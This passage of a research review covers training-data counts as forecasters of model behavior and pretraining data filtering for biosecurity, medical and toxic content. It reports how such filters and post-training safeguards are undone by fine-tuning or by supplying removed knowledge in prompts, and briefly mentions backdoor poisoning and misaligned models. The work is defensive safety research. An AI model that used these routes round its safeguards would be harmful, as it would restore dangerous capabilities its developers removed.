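A forecaster should use the 34-point gap to predict which questions the model will miss on a similar test, but the 10-point effect to predict the benefit of adding text about rare entities, since more text does not make the questions easier. A developer who used the 34-point gap to predict that benefit would expect more than three times the true gain.

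Evidence that real tests have this problem is mixed. Kandpal and colleagues found that people did best on the questions that were rarest in the corpus, possibly because those questions were simpler and came with shorter Wikipedia pages. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found no overall correlation between how common the right answer was, relative to the wrong ones, and the share of students who chose it.

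However, what is hard for people may differ from what is hard for models. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) treats frequency and difficulty as separate influences on what a model memorizes, and notes that the frequency of each fact is hard to control in real corpora because of how they mix facts together.

### Predictors that overlap

A count can also predict a behavior mainly because it correlates with another count that predicts it. Nishida and colleagues tested for this with partial correlations, which measure how closely one count tracks accuracy after removing what the other count can predict. For Pythia-12B, this correction reduced the correlation with accuracy from 0.218 to 0.142 for an entity's total mentions, and from 0.183 to 0.074 for mentions of the exact name in the question. These figures imply that the two counts correlated at about 0.56.

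Either count may work in a forecast as long as the two counts are related in the same way in the next corpus. If a developer adds many pages that call people by nicknames, total mentions will rise but exact-name mentions won't, and the two formulas will give different forecasts.

The weights may not carry over to other models either. The corrected correlation for total mentions fell from 0.132 in the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.064 in the largest, but in Pythia it was higher in the largest model than in the smallest.

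### Differences between training seeds

Two models trained on the same corpus can behave differently if their random seeds differ. The seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally similar across seeds, but two of the largest models were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in their loss during training.

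Agreement on individual answers was much weaker, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement on a four-choice test is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means the models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Many answers therefore depend on something besides the pretraining text.

Results for rare items are likely to vary most between random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that models with different seeds agreed more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. Gender-bias scores also varied widely between the PolyPythias seeds, though van der Wal and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable tests.

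Comparing runs with the same seed removes some of this noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial text improved models with 3 billion parameters. Without the warm-up, the average score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 across three seeds. With it, each model scored 1.7 to 1.9 points higher than the model with the same seed and no warm-up. But on a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single pair of runs could have shown the wrong direction for the effect.

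### Three tests of cause and effect

A forecast about the effect of changing the corpus needs evidence that the text causes the behavior. To get it, researchers can adjust existing data statistically, delete text and retrain, or insert new text in controlled amounts.

#### Adjusting without retraining

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, applied the kind of adjustment shown above to 32 models of an older type, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They first diagrammed everything they assumed could affect the data and the answers. Then, for each subject, they compared the two objects that most often shared a sentence with it. The browser Safari, for example, appeared with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256.

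The prompts included sentences such as "Safari was sold to ___", where the object that co-occurs most often with the subject is probably wrong. These prompts helped to separate reliance on co-occurrence from knowledge of the fact. After adjustment, BERT-base was 18.5 percentage points more likely to answer with an object if it was the one that co-occurred most often with the subject. The effect averaged 17.8 points across 25 similar models with different seeds, and was close to zero in models with random parameters.

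The effect varied by type of fact, from almost nothing for occupations to 58 points for manufacturers. It was only 5.8 points in a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained on the same text as BERT. A forecast based on an average over many types of fact, or on results from one kind of model, could therefore be inaccurate for a particular type of fact or a different kind of model.

This test is easy to run because it needs only counts and existing models' answers. But it assumes that the diagram includes every factor that affects both the count and the answer, and the data cannot confirm this. Agreement between the 25 seeds does not confirm it either, because a missing factor could bias all of them in the same way.

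#### Deleting text

For their deletion test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a second model from scratch, with 30% fewer steps because text had been removed. Nadkarni and colleagues used less compute by restarting OLMo 2 from a saved checkpoint and repeating only 150 to 500 steps on altered text.

In the experiments on facts, removing and replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents) only partly prevented learning. Doing the same for every document that mentioned either half (17% to 44%) prevented it completely, but this larger deletion shows less precisely which text mattered.

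Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the deletions had not made the models worse in general. The researchers repeated each of these runs five times, because training across several processors gave different results even with identical data and starting points.

#### Inserting text

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used random assignment, which balances known and unknown confounds on average. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents added, and compared the resulting model with the official one, which had trained on the same text without them.

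One exposure to a new document raised the probability of each of its tokens by an average of about 2%, relative to the document's matched partner. For scientific papers, the effect on log-probability grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. Papers that the researchers never inserted also became more probable, probably because the model had learned from the other papers. This gain was nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper once, so without the matched partners, the researchers would have greatly overestimated the effect of each document.

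The gains also varied widely between documents. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of the other documents, Banaei and colleagues identified just 3.8% of the inserted ones. A test with a few dozen well-matched pairs can therefore detect an average effect even when the effect on a single document is too noisy to predict.

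*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reduced the compute needed for such tests by running ten experiments in one training run. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the run's 210 billion training tokens. In one experiment, inserting test questions with their answers 4 times raised scores by about 1 percentage point, and inserting them 144 times raised scores by 19 points. A check using short additional training runs found that the experiments had negligible effects on one another.

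| Test | Cost | What a clear result shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical adjustment | Counts and answers from existing models | The count affects behavior, if the diagram is complete | Whether a missing factor explains the result |
| Deleting text | From a few hundred repeated steps to a full second run | Removing this text changes the behavior | Which part of the removed text mattered |
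| Inserting text | A new run, which several experiments can share | How the behavior changes with the amount of text | Whether natural text has the same effect |

### What the evidence can support

Evidence that is good enough for one claim may be too weak for another. Matlin and colleagues distinguish five questions about training data:

- **Which data contributed to the behavior?** Attribution can estimate this, but text that was influential in one run may not be useful in the next.
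- **What might explain the contribution?** Reading the influential documents can suggest a shared property, but the model may have relied on something else.
- **Does the relationship predict unseen outcomes?** Held-out data can test this, but predicting new attribution scores is not the same as predicting what happens when the corpus changes.
- **Does changing the data help?** A controlled comparison can answer this, but success does not prove that the explanation was right or that the change will work elsewhere.
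- **How does the data shape the model's computation?** This requires separate evidence about the model's internals, and the answer may not identify the best data to use.

A developer does not have to answer these questions in order. A filter can work even if nobody knows why.

Matlin and colleagues also give an example of their proposed comparison, in which attribution and less compute-intensive methods get the same total computation. If building a filter from attribution took as much computation as training on 2 billion tokens, a competing method could be given that same amount for training on extra text or trying more mixtures.

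The example requires at least three seeds for each method. Attribution passes only if its filter significantly outperforms the best competing method on new tasks and causes no more than a small loss on unrelated tests, such as half a percentage point of accuracy. If attribution fails this test for two different target abilities, the researchers would consider their position refuted at that scale.

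### The case for simpler methods

Matlin and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that direct trials and simple filters may be enough. A developer choosing between two filters can train a small model with each and keep the filter that works better, without explaining why it does. Coalson and colleagues found that, for toxic language, removing documents flagged by a classifier worked at least as well as using the standard influence ranking. Yu and colleagues report that keyword search outperforms gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks but does worse on others.

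This view is convincing when the harmful text is easy to recognize and a small model already shows the behavior. It is less convincing when nobody would think of the right filter, such as one for the failed software-tool use that attribution flagged. Matlin and colleagues expect attribution to be most useful when a broad category contains text with opposite effects, or when competing explanations lead to different filters. Until someone compares the methods using equal resources, developers have good reason to try the simpler ones first.

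### A specimen test plan

The plan below tests forecasts of birthplaces and toxic language in models with 1 billion parameters. The developer would prepare three versions of the corpus, keeping all, half or none of the text that a toxicity classifier flags, and would replace the removed text with harmless text from the same sources. Training each version with three seeds would take nine runs. Both tests could share these runs if a small trial showed no interaction between them.

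| Step | Birthplaces of scientists | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The model names the right city for 2,000 real scientists | The model writes at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, on 1,000 harmless prompts |
| Count | Documents that mention both the scientist and the city, adjusted for repetition in training | Share of training tokens that the classifier flags |
| Formula | A sigmoid of the logarithm of the count, fitted to an earlier model | A curve fitted to smaller models trained on different shares |
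| Baselines | The earlier model's average accuracy and its answer to each question; counts from another corpus | The earlier model's rate; the rate in the best small model |
| Causal test | Insert 10, 100 or 1,000 statements about invented scientists, assigned at random, and leave others out | Compare the three versions of the corpus, using the same seeds |
| Score | Brier score, plus the error in average accuracy at each dose | Error in percentage points, with human readers checking a sample of the outputs |
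| Failure | The forecast does not beat the best baseline | The forecast does not beat the best baseline, or the rate exceeds a limit set in advance |

The toxic outputs should be scored by a different classifier from the one used to select the text, because using the same one for both would favor the forecast. Testing 200 invented scientists' names at each dose would keep the standard error of accuracy within a single run to about 3.5 percentage points or less.

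The developer should then give all nine models the same post-training, make a separate forecast for the resulting assistants, and repeat every measurement. When Banaei and colleagues did this with their pair of models, 89% of the average effect of inserting a document remained, but the effects on individual pairs before and after post-training correlated at only 0.32. A forecast of average recall might therefore remain accurate even if the model recalls different facts after post-training. The toxicity forecast needs its own check because post-training often targets toxic language directly, so a difference between the base models may shrink or disappear in the assistants.

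## Using forecasts to filter training data for safety

A developer with a tested forecast can use it before training to leave out text that would give the model a harmful capability. The alternative is to train the model on everything, then teach it to refuse harmful requests or try to erase the knowledge. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and modify it, and a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo either measure.

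To build a filter, the developer names the unwanted capability, finds the text that teaches it, chooses whether to remove whole documents or individual tokens, and sets a cut-off for removal. Comparing models trained with and without the filter then shows what else the filtered model loses.

### Naming the capability and finding its text

Directly testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous, so researchers use stand-ins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) targeted knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats, and measured it with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as the subject to remove and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

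O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. In the first, a program searches each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents, and keeps the document in the corpus if it contains fewer than two of the terms. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, and the filter scanned more than 400 million documents. The search cleared 92% of the pretraining documents without using a neural network.

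Many documents that contain two of the terms are about ordinary biology, so in the second stage a small classifier checks each document the search flagged. The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labeled documents. Running it took 0.83% as much computation as training a model.

A keyword search can miss text that teaches a capability without naming it. *Bergson* (2026) describes an attempt to find such text by attribution. The researchers fine-tuned one of the filtered models on 130 million tokens of mostly biology text and estimated how much each token helped it answer biosecurity questions. They then repeated the fine-tuning without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. Loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. However, random removal is a weak baseline, and they did not compare attribution with a classifier.

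### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One used the unfiltered corpus. For another, they removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the main corpus and 9.4% of the documents in the final training stage. A weaker version of this filter used the classifier in the final stage, so it removed only 5% of the documents there.

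The researchers had to revise WMDP-Bio before it could measure this, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing among the four options scores 25%. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a second version in which the model gives a probability to each option separately, without seeing the others.

On this second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not appear to drop.

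The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered topic, over ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards did. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

This protection makes misuse harder but does not prevent it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computation needed to reverse the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the retraining text to be the larger obstacle, because assembling good text on a dangerous subject takes expertise. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

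The filter failed when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still read and reason about biology. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up much of the removed knowledge on the web. The user could find the same pages directly, so the model might add little.

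Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. No combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. The ability to use supplied text could even be an advantage for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company could give vetted researchers a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

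O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false statements about the unwanted subject. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the rewritten versions into the final training stage. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology taught the models enough to guess better.

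### Removing documents or tokens

A document filter keeps or discards each document whole. Suppose a 1,000-token news article about a war includes 60 tokens on a disease spreading among refugees. A developer who wants to remove medical knowledge must either keep those 60 tokens or lose 940 tokens of ordinary news. Such short passages matter because models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

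The researchers labeled individual tokens using features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A language model described what each feature responds to, and about 600 were medical. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations more active than usual. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens on which any medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. In "insert the catheter", this is meant to label the whole phrase instead of only "catheter".

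Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would cost too much. The researchers therefore used the labels for 8.2 million tokens to train a much smaller classifier. It reads in both directions, since the words after "virus" may be the ones that show whether the subject is medicine or computer security. On held-out web text, its F1 score was 0.89. (F1 combines the share of medical tokens that the classifier finds with the share of its flagged tokens that are medical, and 1 is perfect.)

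Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. With masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each of these tokens in the input.

One experiment compared token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, varying the cut-off so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When both filters worsened predictions of medical text equally, token filtering worsened predictions of biology text less, because it kept the harmless parts of documents that mixed harmful and harmless text.

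For larger models, the researchers reported a compute slowdown, which is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

These models' training text grew roughly in proportion to their size, so a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller (the square root of 7,000), with about 21 million parameters. The smallest model in the study had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extrapolating the unfiltered curve to smaller models. The difference between 30 and 7,000 is too large for the extrapolation to change the comparison between documents and tokens.

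The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with filtering scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Some wrong answers were fluent, such as one that listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. Filtering can therefore lead a model to give misinformation instead of correct answers, unless the developer also trains it to decline.

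Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to decline questions on a subject it has hardly read about. They trained each model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, models refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. After document filtering, models refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

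The researchers think the token-filtered models only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to discuss one but refuse to discuss the other.

### Setting the cut-off

A classifier scores each document or token, and the developer sets a cut-off score for removal. Suppose 400,000 documents in a corpus of 400 million teach the unwanted capability. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest removes 380,000 harmful documents and about 4 million harmless ones. A stricter cut-off that catches 99% but wrongly flags 5% removes only 16,000 more harmful documents and about 16 million more harmless ones.

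Running the filter on documents already known to be harmful, and counting how many it catches, is a better check than reading a random sample of what it kept. If a reader finds nothing harmful in 1,000 kept documents, the true share of harmful documents could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence). In this corpus, that is about 1.2 million documents, three times as many harmful documents as there were before filtering, so the sample cannot show how much the filter missed.

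Those known documents have to resemble the real ones, as researchers at Anthropic found. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier, from a list of names to a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had no labeled documents, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones for the comparison. The prompted Claude did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by a much smaller fine-tuned model at 0.94.

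Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire corpus, so the team tried the small model alone and a two-step filter that combined it with Claude. The two-step filter slightly raised the trained model's scores on weapons questions. The researchers suggest this happened because real web pages differed too much from the documents Claude had written. A classifier's score on a labeled test is a forecast of how well the filter will work, and in this case the forecast was wrong about which filter would work better.

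When the team filtered with the small classifier alone, at the cut-off they selected, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the margin over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Performance on general knowledge, code, prose and natural science did not drop significantly. Mathematics results went up at some cut-offs and down at others. The unfiltered model was only slightly better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

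A poor classifier can still make a useful filter. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their token labels, even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. But with a cut-off that removed far more text, sufficiently large models were weak in medicine and fairly good at other subjects, which they could learn from the remaining text. Stricter filtering still lowered performance on everything somewhat.

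### What the missed text can teach

A filter that catches 95% of the statements of a fact makes the fact 20 times rarer. A larger model can learn rarer facts, so it may learn this one from the remaining 5%. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the threshold frequency fell as model size to the power −1.152. A model x times larger therefore offsets the filter when

x^1.152 = 20, so x = 20^(1/1.152) ≈ 13.

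With the theoretical exponent of 1.283, the answer is about 10. A filter that catches 99% of statements makes the fact 100 times rarer, which a model about 54 times larger would offset under the measured exponent. These estimates are extrapolated from invented biographies and assume that the filter catches every kind of statement equally often.

The table applies the calculation to a fact that appears 5,000 times per trillion tokens before filtering and 250 times after. It uses the thresholds derived earlier from the same biographies.

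| Model size | Mentions needed per trillion tokens | Learns the fact without the filter? | Learns it with the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 9,400 | No | No |
| 700 million | 660 | Yes | No |
| 7 billion | 47 | Yes | Yes |

In a developer's tests, this filter would have no visible effect on the smallest model, seem to work perfectly on the middle one, and fail on the largest.

Experiments so far have found the opposite trend, with filtering becoming more effective as models grow. The compute slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins widened as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They cite a study by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend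 in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

These results can fit the calculation if the unwanted subject contains many facts, most of them rare. A larger model trained on the full corpus then learns many facts that a smaller one does not. A larger model trained on the filtered corpus also learns some from text the filter missed, but fewer, so the gap between the two models grows even as the filter fails for the more common facts.

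Another difference is that the experiments compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, whereas the calculation concerns what the filtered model knows. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, both filtered and unfiltered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they got larger, but the filtered models improved only 36% as much. A safety team worried about a particular level of ability would have to track the filtered model's own score, which can rise even as the filter appears to work better.

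Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown from filtering grows with model size. If a filter thinned every fact equally, the slowdown would stay constant, and the filtered model would always match an unfiltered model about 13 times smaller. Their classifier may catch technical writing more completely than casual mentions. Small models learn mostly the common facts found in casual text, so they would then lose less than large models. This explanation is a guess, since the study did not measure what the classifier missed at each level of difficulty.

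Nobody knows whether the trend continues in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse if such models learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that filtering misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The calculation also does not cover planted backdoors, which depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data.

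A developer can also use the removed text to train against the capability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on a filtered corpus with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring a 1-billion-parameter model's ability to predict such text then took more than 20 times as much retraining text as it did after filtering alone.

### What a broad filter costs

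The simplest way to reduce leakage is to remove more text, such as all of virology instead of only the alarming parts. The main objection is that the same text is often useful for both attack and defense. Maintainers can use a description of how intruders exploit a flaw in a program to fix it, and a paper on how a virus spreads can help someone design a vaccine. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as a pair that filtering may be unable to separate. O'Brien and colleagues' general tests would not detect a loss of defensive knowledge, because they measure school subjects, reading and common sense.

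A broader filter does not always give much more protection. Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter for proteins from human-infecting viruses with one for all viral proteins and their close relatives. The broad filter removed 42 times as many entries, but in a 650-million-parameter model it raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Neither filter changed performance on other proteins much. A narrower filter also tended to affect only the virus families it removed, so these models had not generalized from one family to another. That is encouraging for forecasts based on counts, though facts in ordinary text may be more closely related than virus families are.

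The experiment also shows the limits of filtering. Training the models on the removed families restored most of what they had lost. The cost rose with model size but was under $80 even for the largest model.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a narrow filter that removes only biology with a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It tests both against a method that confines the unwanted knowledge to certain parameters during training, so that the developer can delete them afterward. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this method yields two models from one training run. The developer could release the reduced version and keep the complete one for trusted users.

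Removing harmless text may also hurt model performance more as developers run short of data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested filters meant to improve quality, such as one that drops repetitive pages. They trained models repeatedly on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The raw text gave the worst results with little computation, but with enough training it gave the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters.

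Even documents with their words in random order improved the larger models. The researchers' explanation is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". If so, a large model could also learn from the fragments that a safety filter leaves behind. Mohri and colleagues did not test safety filters, however. A developer might also accept a worse model in exchange for a safer one.

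### When harmful text makes correction easier

Some researchers argue for keeping certain kinds of harmful text on safety grounds. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of fairly clean text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the corpus, depending on the model. The researchers then tried several ways of making each model less toxic.

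The table shows average toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting some of the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity during text generation.

| Correction | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
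| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

A forecast based on the amount of toxic text would have correctly predicted the toxicity of the base models, but not that of any corrected version. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the level of the model trained on clean text.

Li and colleagues think a model that has read more abuse forms a clearer internal concept of it, which later training can suppress without disturbing much else. Simple classifiers did detect toxic text more accurately from the activations of the model trained with 4chan. Tice and colleagues' results are consistent with this idea, since their post-trained model was less misaligned when documents about badly behaved AI were spread throughout training.

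The evidence is limited because the models were small and the researchers trained each version only twice. Stronger steering cut toxicity further but made the models, including the one trained with 4chan, noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning, a standard part of post-training, showed only a slight benefit. Anyone using another corpus or model would also have to find the best share of toxic text again.

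These results seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where removing text made the models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the removed text teaches different things. Precise technical facts come from a small set of documents, so a model that is not trained on those documents cannot state them. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn the necessary words from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues also retested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models.

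Casper and colleagues reach a similar view in their review, but they distinguish between broad and narrow filters. They conclude that filtering out an entire scientific field can give lasting protection, but that filtering out a niche topic within a field may not, because a model might reconstruct the topic from the science around it. Maiwald and colleagues' protein results support narrow filters, but this possibility weakens the case for them.

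### What developers filter

Developers rarely publish enough detail for others to judge their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering in 2025, but none gave precise information on what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Casper and colleagues made the same complaint in 2026 and cited a test in which a filter for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective.

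Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company prepared the training data for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicates to reduce memorization, filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and deleted or masked personal information. It plans to add filters aimed at individual harms for future models.

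For now, Beam's protection against dangerous requests therefore comes mainly from post-training. The model declines or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over types of harm. Post-training safeguards are the easiest kind to undo once the weights are public. Reflection AI considers the added risk limited because comparable open models already exist.

Developers of biological models name their exclusions more precisely. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi). The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Databases label each sequence by species, so these developers can define a category and count its members almost exactly, which is impossible for most dangerous knowledge in web text.

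### When counts are enough

Counts alone can justify removing text that is itself the problem, such as a private phone number or hundreds of copies of one page. They also make a good case for removing specialized facts that appear mostly in recognizable documents, if the filter leaves far fewer mentions than the planned model would need to learn them. If the model would need about 50 mentions per trillion tokens and the filter leaves two, the decision would be the same even if the estimate of 50 were ten times too high.

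Other removals need a trial, in which the developer trains matched models with and without the filter.

| Text the developer wants to remove | Why counts are not enough | What the trial should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts close to the threshold | A small error in the count or the exponent reverses the forecast | Recall at several model sizes |
| Text useful for both attack and defense | A count does not show which use the model would lose | Performance on defensive tasks as well as harmful ones |
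| A niche topic within a field that stays in | The model may infer it from related text | Questions that require such inference |
| Toxic language | More of it can make correction easier | Toxicity after post-training |
| Discussion of AI misbehavior | The effect depends on when the model reads it | Behavior after post-training, including actions as an agent |

A trial on a single small model can mislead, so the developer should train pairs of models at several sizes, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and plot the filtered models' scores as well as the gap between each pair. If the filtered models' scores rise above chance before the largest size tested, the filter needs a stricter cut-off or a second safeguard.

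The trial should also include questions with the relevant text in the prompt, because a model with web search will often retrieve such text. Neither the count nor an ordinary test would reveal a weakness that appears only when the model is given the text.
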